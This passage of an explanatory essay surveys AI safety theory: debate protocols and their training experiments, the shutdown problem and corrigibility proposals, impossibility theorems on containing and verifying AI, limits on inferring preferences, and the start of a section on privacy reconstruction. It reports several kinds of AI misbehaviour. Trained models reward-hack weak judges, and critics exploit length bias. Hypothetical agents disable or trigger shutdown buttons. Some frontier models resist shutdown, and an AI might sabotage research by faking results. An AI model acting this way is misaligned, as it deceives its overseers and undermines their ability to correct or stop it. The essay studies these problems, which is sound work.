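- Her argument must be *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims can't make a large difference to the main claim.
- Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and each claim can split into only a few subclaims. The bound on Bob's work grows about eightfold for each extra subclaim.
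- Training must reach an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob gives his best response.

If all this holds, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly. The guarantee applies to her average performance over many questions, so the judge may still get some debates wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain stability with a claim about medical research. In a small version of their example, four of six studies find that a drug works. For the majority to disappear, at least one of those four must be wrong. If exactly one is always wrong, and each is equally likely to be, each has a 25% chance of error, but the majority always disappears. So the chance that the main claim is wrong can be up to four times the error in each subclaim. In a proof with six steps that must all be correct, the same reasoning gives each step about a 17% chance of error while the proof always fails,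 so the error can grow sixfold. With three layers of subclaims, these factors become 64 and 216. Ignoring constants, training needs roughly that many debates before it gets a useful signal.

Stability matters only when Alice is honest. If she lies, Bob can keep her average score low even when her argument is unstable. If she tells the truth but has only an unstable argument, she also loses, so the protocol rejects some true claims to be safe.

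The first version of the theorem was wrong. It measured stability by the probability of each subclaim given the ones before it, instead of the probability of each subclaim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are now co-authors. Even the corrected proof shows only that a good enough Bob exists. Nobody can build him by following the proof, because the construction keeps checking his estimates against the truth. Developers have to hope that training will produce him.

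#### Does it solve the original problem?

Beth Barnes was impressed by the theorem but doubted that it should change people's minds much. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), she said she didn't think the protocol solved the examples from 2020. Judges could always have protected themselves by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was accepting the honest ones, many of which also need every step to be right. She was commenting on the version with the mistake, but the corrected definition still penalizes such arguments, as the six-step proof shows.

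Irving agreed that the result shouldn't settle whether obfuscation is a problem, and wanted more experiments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a partial answer in which Lean is used to check mathematical subclaims and debate is used for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. They prove that a stable argument exists whenever there is enough independent evidence, but nobody knows how often there is enough for the questions people care about.

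Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theorem assumes they are the same model or very similar ones. A third asked about judges with a consistent bias, such as finding pleasant claims more believable. Irving called this a big issue that the protocol doesn't solve.

### From theorems to training

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl and colleagues, 2025), led by the UK AI Security Institute, describes what else developers would need to make a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Its example is an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by faking results. The company would have to show that the AI has become good at debate, that this makes it mostly honest, that it won't become much less honest in use, and that the company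 can tolerate some errors. According to the paper's online summary, debate also needs good human judgements, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and a guarantee that training explores enough of the AI's options. Even then, the safety case covers only situations where a few mistakes wouldn't be disastrous.

The best evidence for the first two claims comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge and rewarded the solutions it judged correct. In the debate version, the judge first read a critic's argument that the solution was wrong. The critic was the model being trained, given different instructions, and it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution.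 For comparison, the researchers also trained the model with an answer key.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge after reading a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap, but it helped more later in training. With the judge alone, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. This stability probably matters more than the extra two percentage points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

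The critic also exploited the judge's bias towards length. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words, which fixed the problem but left less room for useful explanations. They report that critics in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

This was a much simpler game than prover–estimator debate. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on something closer to the full protocol, using questions about long passages. The training didn't work. The prover's behaviour barely changed, its average reward stayed near or below zero, and the smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample transcript, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou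 blame a basic mismatch between the theory's incentives and how models learn, though they don't regard the result as refuting the theory. They also list small models, short debates and unreliable feedback as limitations, and the experiment can't really separate these explanations. The training never got far enough to test obfuscated arguments.

Other researchers have tested whether debate helps a judge without any training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tried five pairs of models on programming and logic tasks. In three pairs, the judge did significantly better with debate than with a single adviser. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Further rebuttals made no measurable difference. This is somewhat discouraging for recursive debate,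 which relies on many rounds, although these tasks may not have needed them.

People seem to benefit from debate more consistently than AI judges do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, arguing about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser didn't help. When the researchers combined several people's answers by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

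Judges chose between only two answers, so the average human judge still did little better than chance after the debate. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Barnes has argued that experiments should aim for judges to be right very reliably, rather than for a significant improvement over some baseline. Debate between strong models is still far from meeting that standard.

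### The shutdown problem

In 2015 Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong described the shutdown problem in the paper *Corrigibility*. They wanted an agent that shuts down when people press a button, doesn't prevent or cause the press, keeps the button working, and makes sure any agents it builds do the same.

Suppose an agent running a factory expects to earn 100 points if it stays on and none if it shuts down, which gives it a good reason to disable its shutdown button. The paper considered *utility indifference*, which compensates the agent for shutting down. If someone presses the button, the agent gets enough extra points to match what it would have expected to earn from the same plan without the press. The agent in the factory then expects 100 points either way.

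However, an agent that doesn't care about its shutdown button has no reason to keep it working. If the button's wire is fraying and repairing it would lower the agent's score by one point, the agent won't repair it. It may also build helpers without a shutdown button if leaving it out saves points.

The compensation can even give the agent a reason to cause a button press. Suppose a risky plan earns 150 points half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 75, while a safe plan always earns 100. If the agent can arrange for people to press the button exactly when the risky plan fails, it gets 150 points from the plan when it succeeds and 150 from the compensation when it fails, so it chooses the risky plan. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they had examined met all their conditions.

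#### Thornley's theorems

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley looked for the assumptions behind these failures. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes his basic case, in which an agent can press the button, leave it alone, or prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley assumes that the agent has preferences between whole histories and between gambles over them, and that it plans by working backwards from its last choice. He proves that the agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and that it will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press.

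The agent needs to have no preference between shutting down early and shutting down late. This is very hard to achieve if its preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or values them equally. Suppose an agent that collects coins is indifferent between getting three coins before an early shutdown and five before a late one. If the late option improves to six coins, the agent prefers it to five, and therefore also to the early option. It then has a reason to prevent an early shutdown. Almost any change in the numbers has a similar effect, so an agent with complete preferences will nearly always care when it shuts down.

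Thornley therefore drops completeness. His agent has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It prefers six coins to five before a late shutdown, and four to three before an early one, but it has no preference between a late shutdown and an early one, even if one of them comes with an extra coin. Similarly, someone who can't choose between two careers may still be unable to choose after one of them offers an extra $100 a year.

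#### Are incomplete preferences irrational?

*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists several theorists who reject completeness as a requirement of rationality, and notes that it has looked like a problem since the start of modern decision theory. Many other decision theorists treat it as part of rationality.

A common objection is that others could exploit an agent with gaps in its preferences. The agent might swap six coins late for three coins early, since it doesn't prefer either. It might then swap those three for five coins late, for the same reason, and end up a coin worse off. Thornley has replied that the agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

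*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that an agent with incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of outcomes also can't satisfy both of two plausible rules for preferences between gambles. Under Independence, mixing the same third possibility into two gambles shouldn't change which one the agent prefers. Under Negative Dominance, the agent shouldn't prefer one gamble to another unless it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second.

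For example, suppose a shopper values apples and oranges on separate scales, and prefers one option to another if, and only if, it has a higher average on both. A coin flip for four apples or four oranges gives an average of two of each, so the shopper prefers it to a guaranteed basket with one of each. But the shopper doesn't prefer either outcome of the flip to the basket, because four apples come with no orange and four oranges come with no apple. A real agent always faces gambles about when people will switch it off, so Thornley needs rules for gambles that don't bring back a preference about shutdown.

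#### Training agents not to mind

Thornley and four colleagues tested the idea on simple agents in *gridworlds*, which are small computer mazes made of squares. The agents could collect coins and press a button that delayed shutdown. Their reward shrank each time they repeated a run length, so the best strategy was to choose the length at random, then collect as many coins as possible in that time. The agents learned to do both. In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained more gridworld agents with this reward.

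An agent like this still delays its shutdown some of the time. Thornley hopes that it won't give up anything to delay it, and that more capable agents would learn the same attitude. Experiments with a few coins in a maze are very weak evidence of whether either hope is right.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) returns to compensation. The agent predicts the reward it would get if it refused to shut down, and receives that amount whether it refuses or accepts, plus a bonus for accepting. It ignores later rewards, so it shouldn't try to influence whether people ask it to shut down. In two of the four gridworld tests, 89% and 92% of trained agents accepted shutdown, while under 10% of agents trained on other rewards did. Some agents didn't learn the best strategy and just pursued their goal.

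### Nayebi's guarantees

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a robot can't be both useful and willing to shut down if it adds its scores for the two, unless its view of shutdown depends on what the person has told it. It proposes that the robot give absolute priority to the instruction to shut down.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, develops a more detailed system of priorities. Aran Nayebi had already proved lower bounds on how much communication people and AI systems need to agree on many values, so he looked for a small set of values that would be enough for safety. He also proved that no single unrestricted reward can guarantee everything that Soares and colleagues wanted. His agent has five separate scores, in order of priority:

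1. waiting for people's approval;
2. keeping the off switch working;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding large side effects;
5. doing its task.

Suppose waiting for approval scores 1, acting without it scores 0, and the task scores up to 10. If the agent adds these scores, it will act without approval whenever doing so raises its task score by more than 1. If the score for waiting is multiplied by 20, no task score can make up for not waiting. But no multiplier would be safe if the task score had no upper limit. Nayebi therefore requires limits on every score and large enough gaps between their weights. The agent can then maximize a single total without trading safety for performance.

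Under these conditions, he proves that the best strategy is corrigible in a single round of a game in which the human and the agent may each see only part of the situation. The human doesn't have to be rational. A second theorem extends this result to many rounds and to agents that the first agent creates, and it allows for mistakes in planning and in learning the five scores. The upper limit on the chance of a safety failure grows in proportion to these mistakes, so small mistakes don't invalidate the guarantee.

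The hard part is learning accurate scores, including for rare and dangerous situations. The guarantee also doesn't help people check whether a hacked agent still has the right priorities.

A reader of Nayebi's post, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, objected that strict priorities could make an agent useless. If two plans differed by one in a million in the chance that the off switch would someday fail, the agent would have to choose the safer plan, even if the other did far more good. Since any two plans are unlikely to be exactly equally safe, the agent might never consider its task. Nayebi replied that the first four scores test only the agent's next step. For instance, the agent fully satisfies the first one by waiting. Only the task score covers later steps. The reader agreed that this worked in theory but thought it would be hard to build a real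 AI that considered safety only one step ahead.

### What the failures were good for

The obfuscated arguments problem came from experiments with people, and nobody has proved that every form of debate must suffer from it. It gave researchers a specific way of cheating to test each new protocol against. It also showed that the 2018 theorem had left out how much work the honest side has to do. Barnes and Christiano had already identified short arguments and robust ones as exceptions, and it took another three to five years to turn these into protocols with proofs. The newer theorems are about debaters that could exist, though they cover much less than PSPACE.

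The shutdown theorems are more abstract and have led to more varied proposals, because each proposal drops a different assumption. Thornley's agent can't compare some outcomes, Nayebi's can't trade some goals for others, and the one in *Corrigibility Transformation* ignores later rewards. Nobody has found a single way to cheat that defeats all three, but researchers have also tested them much less.

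Debate is closer to being used in frontier models. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 without training it to debate, and Kenton and colleagues trained a capable but smaller model with one round of criticism. Neither group tested the full 2025 protocol or whether debate can defeat a carefully obfuscated argument.

So far, experiments on frontier models have mostly measured the shutdown problem rather than tested solutions to it. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish reported in 2026 that unfinished tasks lead some frontier models to resist shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026) gives a way to turn any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown test, which should make the problem easier to measure. The published tests of Thornley's reward and of *Corrigibility Transformation* described here used gridworlds, and Nayebi says it is still an open question how well his approach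 would scale to current language models.

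## What do the theorems about uncontrollable AI prove?

The shutdown theorems ruled out some designs and led researchers to others. The best proofs in another, better-known group of results are sound, but they concern tasks much harder than keeping one particular AI under control. People nevertheless cite these results as proof that nobody could contain, verify or control a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field.

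### A perfect test for harmful programs

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that containing a superintelligence is impossible because of Turing's halting problem.

To see why the halting problem has no solution, suppose somebody writes a program called Predict that always determines correctly whether any given program would eventually halt on any given input. Somebody else could then write a program called Contrary, which receives a program's code and uses Predict to check whether that program would halt if it received its own code as input. Contrary runs forever if Predict outputs yes, and halts if Predict outputs no. When Contrary receives its own code, either output is wrong, so Predict can't exist.

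Alfonseca and colleagues call an AI containable if some control method stops it whenever it would harm people and otherwise lets it act. This needs a harm checker that gives the right answer for every program and every input. But for any program T and any input I, we can write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then harms somebody. The new program causes harm exactly when T halts. A perfect harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no such checker can exist.

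Rice's theorem extends this to almost any question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no single test can correctly sort all programs into the two groups. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people might not even be able to tell when a machine has become superintelligent. The theorem applies only to behaviour, so it is still possible to check whether a program's text is under 100 lines long or contains a particular instruction.

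#### Programs that people can check

These proofs rule out a test that always answers and is always right, but not one that sometimes answers "I don't know". They also don't rule out writing programs that are easy to check.

Suppose an electric heater's controller requests a power setting from a complicated program. It waits at most one second, then sets the heater to the program's output or to 2 kilowatts, whichever is lower. If the program returns nothing in that time, the controller turns the heater off. An engineer can prove, without understanding the program, that the controller never sets the heater above 2 kilowatts.

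Similarly, a gatekeeper could refuse to run any program that doesn't come with a proof of safety. It would refuse some harmless programs, so it wouldn't count as containment under Alfonseca and colleagues' definition. But if the proofs covered every kind of harm, it would never run a harmful program.

Alfonseca and colleagues knew that engineers verify restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling. They thought verification couldn't help with a superintelligence, because its programming language could express any computation, it would have powerful sensors, and its input would be the state of the world. The language isn't much of an obstacle. C can express any computation too, and researchers have proved that a small operating-system kernel written in C meets its specification. Being able to run any program also doesn't necessarily make it impossible to predict whether an AI will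 harm people. The proof assumes that the AI's language includes an operation that harms people, but an AI that never used this operation would be harmless on every input.

The point about the state of the world is more worrying. Engineers can write down a limit of 2 kilowatts, but nobody knows how to write down "don't harm people" as precisely. The theorem doesn't address this problem because it assumes people have already solved it.

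Alfonseca and colleagues also compared containment with the busy beaver problem, which is to find the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it halts. No method can solve this problem for every size, but one small size has been solved. In 2016, the record for that size was 4,098 symbols after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had proved that about 40 remaining programs would run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration settled all of them with a computer-checked proof, and the record turned out to be the maximum.

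The paper notes that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war. It expresses doubt that the same practical confidence is justified for a superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't come from the theorem.

### New versions in 2026

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. Each program must follow three rules: it must never open a safe, it must publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives, and it must eventually answer every customer. The gatekeeper has no time limit, but it needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

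One program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program will never open the safe if and only if no such number exists, which is Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem. Running the program for a million steps reveals nothing wrong, but no amount of watching can prove that it will never open the safe. If it did open the safe, that would prove it was unsafe. For the other two rules, even some violations are impossible to confirm. For example, a customer who has waited a year for an answer might still get one tomorrow.

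Pérez-Acle proves that any correct list of safe programs that takes n bits to describe leaves out some safe program about n bits long. A longer list therefore covers more safe programs, but never all of them. Putting a time limit on programs makes all three rules checkable, but for some programs an always-correct checker needs nearly the full time limit.

The paper says that it does not show that deployed agents fail, and its simulations of 2.2 million random programs suggest that the obstruction comes from programs designed to cause trouble rather than typical ones. It also gives a relaxation in which the gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none it must refuse, instead of a verdict on every program. For example, if a company must run 50 payroll programs and can prove that they are safe, it can allow those 50 and refuse everything else.

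Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, derives a similar limit by a different method. For any fixed verifier that never approves an unsafe system, there is a level of complexity beyond which it can't certify safe systems. Hasan suggests that each system should come with its own proof, which is close to how people verify programs now.

Real computers have limited memory, so a program on one must eventually either halt or return to a state it has already been in, and somebody could in principle find out which. But checking may be impractical, since even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider a language model connected to a general-purpose computer, which is how developers build current AI agents. They show that without limits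 on the model's context and running time, no algorithm can always predict whether the agent will run something equivalent to a given dangerous program, so blacklists, whitelists and other guardrails can't be perfect. With those limits, an algorithm can always find the answer, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so this may take far too long. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) likewise separates questions that no algorithm can answer from finite ones that are merely intractable.

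Franco and Gershenson add that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. For example, two heaters that each draw a safe 2 kilowatts can together overload a circuit that supplies only 3. Proving that each heater is safe wouldn't reveal the overload, so somebody has to verify the combination as well.

### Behaviour doesn't determine preferences

Nobody can write down everything people want, so an AI might try to infer it from their behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing behavior is not enough to determine what people want.

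The theorem assumes that the AI already knows what a person would do in every situation, which makes the AI's task as easy as possible. This complete description of behaviour is the person's *policy*, π. The AI has to explain the policy with a reward function R, which scores what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes any mistakes the person tends to make. An explanation fits if p(R) = π.

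Suppose Maya always chooses tea over coffee. At least three explanations fit:

| What Maya wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Tea | She takes what she wants |
| Coffee | She always takes the opposite of what she wants |
| Neither in particular | She takes tea whatever she wants |

The general proof uses the last row. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. So the AI can't rule out any reward function, however much of Maya's behaviour it observes. Whatever the AI does on her behalf, some reward function that fits her behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

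Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't help identify what people want. If "Maya wants tea and chooses well" is a short description, "Maya wants the opposite and chooses badly" is hardly longer, because it only reverses both parts. Some of the simplest explanations are also useless, such as that people want to do exactly what they do. A realistic explanation has to include many details about human mistakes. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay, and seem to have a larger effect for chocolate than for wine.

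They prove the result about reversed preferences for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that realistic explanations are more complicated than the useless ones. Their evidence is that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that centuries of work on human rationality haven't produced a simple theory.

#### What has to be added

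The AI needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People must already share some of these, because they often agree on when someone else is being irrational.

A common assumption is that people usually choose what they prefer and make occasional random mistakes. This rules out the coffee-loving Maya, but it leads to wrong conclusions when people's mistakes aren't random. For example, someone who always underestimates journey times would appear to like being late.

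Asking Maya what she wants doesn't get around the theorem by itself, because her answer is also behaviour. The AI still has to assume that she knows what she wants and answers truthfully. That assumption is very reasonable for tea, but less so for complicated political or medical choices.

Looking inside the person might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob is playing confidently, and she stays in. She might want money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she might want to flatter Bob by losing, and expect him to win because he seems confident. Her choice is the same either way, but her reasoning is different. To tell the two motives apart this way, the AI would have to know which parts of Alice's brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's mood. ARC faced a version of this problem when it tried to find the predictor's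 information about the diamond.

### How much do agents need to tell each other?

Before designing the corrigible agent described in the last section, Aran Nayebi studied how hard it is to agree on many objectives. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) considers N agents, some of them people, and M objectives, such as how honest or harmful a plan is. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates for every objective are within ε of each other. Nayebi assumes they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

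Even so, for some objectives and starting beliefs, every method of communicating needs on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. The logarithm is there because describing a number between 0 and 1 to within ε means picking one of about 1/ε possibilities. In the worst case, agreeing on one objective doesn't help with the next, so the cost grows in proportion to M. The N² reflects the number of pairs of agents. If the AI systems have to agree only with people and not with each other, fewer pairs matter.

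Suppose five agents must agree on ten objectives to within 1%. Ignoring constant factors, they need 10 × 25 × 6.6, or about 1,700 bits, roughly two sentences of text. With 100 agents and 1,000 objectives, they need about 66 million bits, or 8 megabytes. These are small amounts for a computer, though people would take a long time to supply them.

The amount of communication required becomes absurd if the number of objectives is astronomically large. A world described by only 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ possible states. If each state needed its own objective, the five agents would have to exchange about 2 × 10³² bits. Nayebi concludes that aligning AI with all human values is intractable. However, the lower bound shows only that some sets of objectives require this much communication. Nobody has shown that human values resemble those sets, and people's values seem to overlap a good deal,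 since somebody who objects to lies will usually object to forged documents too.

Nayebi also gives bounds that depend on D, the number of states relevant to the task. Under further assumptions about how the agents communicate, the resources they need grow in proportion to D. If the agents have limited computing power and learn by sampling, the resources needed can grow exponentially when rare events matter. In one of his examples, they exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* infers from this that in large, complicated environments an AI will inevitably find ways to score well without doing what its developers wanted. This seems right if the AI has to behave well in every rare case.

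Nayebi proposes relaxing the problem by using fewer objectives and concentrating on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous. A coding assistant, for example, needs to write working code but doesn't have to settle moral questions. Nayebi based his corrigible agent, with its five scores, on this advice. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, the peer-reviewed version of the lower bounds, appeared at AAAI 2026, a major AI conference.

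### From many theorems to one big claim

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collected more than 40 results and sorted them by what causes the impossibility:

- **Deduction.** A finite set of rules can't settle every question. This covers the halting problem and the containment theorem.
- **Indistinguishability.** Different causes produce the same data, as with Maya's preferences.
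- **Induction.** Limited experience fits many possible patterns, and no learning method is best for all of them.
- **Trade-offs.** People can't have everything they want at once, as in Arrow's theorem and the theorems about risk scores.
- **Intractability.** A solution exists but takes too much time or memory.

The survey also records whether each result has been proved. It lists the containment result as proved, but lists two others as unproved: Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it, and the claim that nobody can make an AI that lets people interrupt it. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe the proofs of their own three new results as sketches. They reasonably conclude that the deductive theorems rule out 100% guarantees of security.

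Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes much further in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). According to Brcic's short list, *Impossibility theorems in AI*, he claims that humanity can't stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. Brcic and Yampolskiy's joint survey marks the proof of uncontrollability as not rigorous and as holding "under degenerate conditions".

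Control can mean several things, which is part of the difficulty, and Yampolskiy distinguishes four types. Suppose a traveller tells an AI to book the cheapest flight to a wedding. Under explicit control, the AI books the cheapest flight even if it leaves at 3 a.m. and takes two days. Under implicit control, it uses common sense to exclude flights like that. Under aligned control, it works out that the traveller wants to arrive in time for the ceremony. Under delegated control, it decides what would be best for the traveller in the long run, and might not book a flight at all. An argument that one type of control is impossible may not apply to the others.

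According to Brcic's list, some of the proofs in this area use a version of the liar paradox. For example, no AI can obey the order "disobey this order", but people don't need an AI that can. Other proofs define a superintelligence as strictly more intelligent than people, then derive a limit on what people can do with it. If people could always predict its exact choices, they could make the same choices themselves, so it wouldn't be more intelligent than they are. But people may not need exact predictions. A beginner can't predict a chess program's next move, but can be sure it will be legal if other software rejects illegal moves. It is a serious question whether people could enforce such limits on a superintelligence that was trying to get around them, and we can't settle it by definition.

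### The Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes perhaps the strongest claim, that safe and highly capable machine learning is logically impossible. Its argument starts with the "Enumeration Paradox". People use machine learning because they can't list every rule a system should follow. To teach a system a safety rule, they need examples that cover the whole rule, but they can't produce those examples unless they already know the whole rule.

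The same argument would apply to recognizing cats. Nobody can list every rule for what a cat looks like, or collect pictures of all possible cats, but neural networks learn to recognize cats they have never seen. The networks do make mistakes, so the paradox may be a reason to doubt that learning from examples can ever be perfect, but it doesn't show how often a trained system will fail.

Yao then gives five mathematical arguments:

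- **Safe systems take up no volume among all possible systems.** Whole numbers also take up no length on the number line, but people have no trouble finding one. Developers don't choose AI systems by picking them at random.
- **Verifying safety is coNP-complete.** An input that makes a system fail is a short proof that it is unsafe, but a safe system may have no short proof that it is safe. This is a worst-case result, and developers can try to build systems that are easier to check.
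- **Learning to avoid rare disasters requires many examples of them.** This may be true of learning from raw data alone. But ARC's estimates for small random networks didn't rely on examples of the rare event.
- **Safety rules contain too much information to store in any feasible network.** Elsewhere, the preprint calls safety "a highly compressible concept", which is hard to reconcile with this.
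- **Training for capability works against safety.** Whether this is true of a particular system is something that experiments could test.

The preprint explicitly assumes that a system is safe only if somebody has proved that it won't cause a catastrophe on any possible input. It also assumes that society tolerates less risk as systems become more powerful, so the permitted error rate approaches zero as capability grows without limit. But no real system has unlimited capability. Suppose people accept an accident that kills ten people once in 1,000 years, and reduce the acceptable frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. They would then accept one that kills 10,000 people once in a million years, which is a very strict limit but still above zero.

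Yao argues that the impossibility results still hold when small errors are allowed, under general conditions. Those conditions matter a great deal because allowing even small errors can change a result. For example, the points on a line drawn on paper cover no area, but the points within a millimetre of it do.

The preprint also concludes that no AI system can be safety-critical in the usual engineering sense, because engineers would have to list every way it could fail. Yet it cites Reluplex, a tool whose creators used it to prove safety properties of small neural networks for a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks have only a few inputs, so the proofs are little evidence about large language models, but they contradict a claim about all AI. A check of the core theorems in Lean was still in progress when the preprint appeared in June 2025. Until somebody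 completes that check or experts review the proofs, the theorems are better treated as arguments than as established results.

### Which results apply to systems in training now?

Most of these results belong to one of three groups, and each group leaves developers something different to try:

| What the result says | Examples | What developers can try |
|---|---|---|
| No single test works for every possible program | Alfonseca and colleagues, Pérez-Acle, Hasan | Refuse some safe programs, or ask for a proof with each one |
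| Some cases are extremely hard | Franco and Gershenson on finite agents, Yao on verification | Design systems that avoid the hard cases |
| Every method has a minimum cost | Nayebi on communication, Pérez-Acle on time limits | Use fewer objectives or shorter runs |

The results about every possible program have become more relevant since 2016, because AI agents now write and run their own code. Developers who check this code can't guarantee that they will approve every safe program and block every unsafe one. They can still limit how long the code runs and which operations it uses. But the theorems don't show how much useful work developers would have to refuse, which is the practical question.

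Nayebi's results suggest a similar compromise for the agents themselves. He proves that no method can verify the safety of every agent, including hacked ones, over unlimited time, but a randomized algorithm can check safety over a fixed number of steps in polynomial time. He recommends repeating short checks, much as developers already test their models. A check of 1,000 steps gives no guarantee about step 1,001, so the agent needs another check before it continues.

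Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't fit any of the three groups. It holds for everybody's behaviour, doesn't depend on a strange program or an unlucky case, and can't be overcome with more computing power. It probably bears most directly on how developers train language models today. When developers use people's ratings, they usually assume that raters tend to prefer the better answer and make mostly random mistakes. If raters consistently give higher scores to answers that flatter them, the model will learn that people want flattery, and collecting more ratings of the same kind won't correct it.

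## Have arguments from impossibility changed what institutions do?

Governments have sometimes had to decide whether to change a policy because of an impossibility result, or because of a looser argument that something can't be done. A theorem about privacy led the US Census Bureau to change how it publishes statistics. An engineering argument about missile defence supported a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated that the explosion wouldn't set fire to the atmosphere, and the test went ahead.

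### Too many accurate statistics

A census office keeps people's answers secret but publishes tables of totals. Suppose three people live on a block. One table lists a man in his 20s, a woman in her 20s and a woman in her 70s. Another lists two white people in their 20s and one Asian person in their 70s. Neither table gives sex and race together, but anyone who compares them can tell that the woman in her 70s is Asian.

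In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that this problem is very general. They considered a database that holds a secret 0 or 1 for each of n people. Outsiders can ask how many people in any group have a 1, and the owner may protect people by giving answers that are off by up to E. They showed that somebody who asks about every group can recover all but at most 4E of the secrets.

The attacker looks for a list of 0s and 1s that fits every answer to within E. At least one exists, because the true list fits. Some people may have a 0 in the true list and a 1 in the attacker's. Both lists' totals for this group are within E of the owner's answer, so the totals differ by at most 2E. That difference is exactly the number of people in the group, so the group has at most 2E people. The same limit applies to the people with the opposite mistake, so the attacker makes at most 4E mistakes altogether.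 With 1,000 people and answers accurate to within 25, the attacker gets at least 900 secrets right.

Nobody could ask about every possible group drawn from 1,000 people, since there are about 10³⁰¹ of them. But Dinur and Nissim also proved that if the errors are much smaller than √n, an attacker can recover nearly everything from a realistic number of questions about random groups. To prevent this, the database's owner has to give less accurate answers or answer fewer questions. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* calls this a fundamental law and credits its discovery with leading directly to a new definition of privacy.

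### Adding noise

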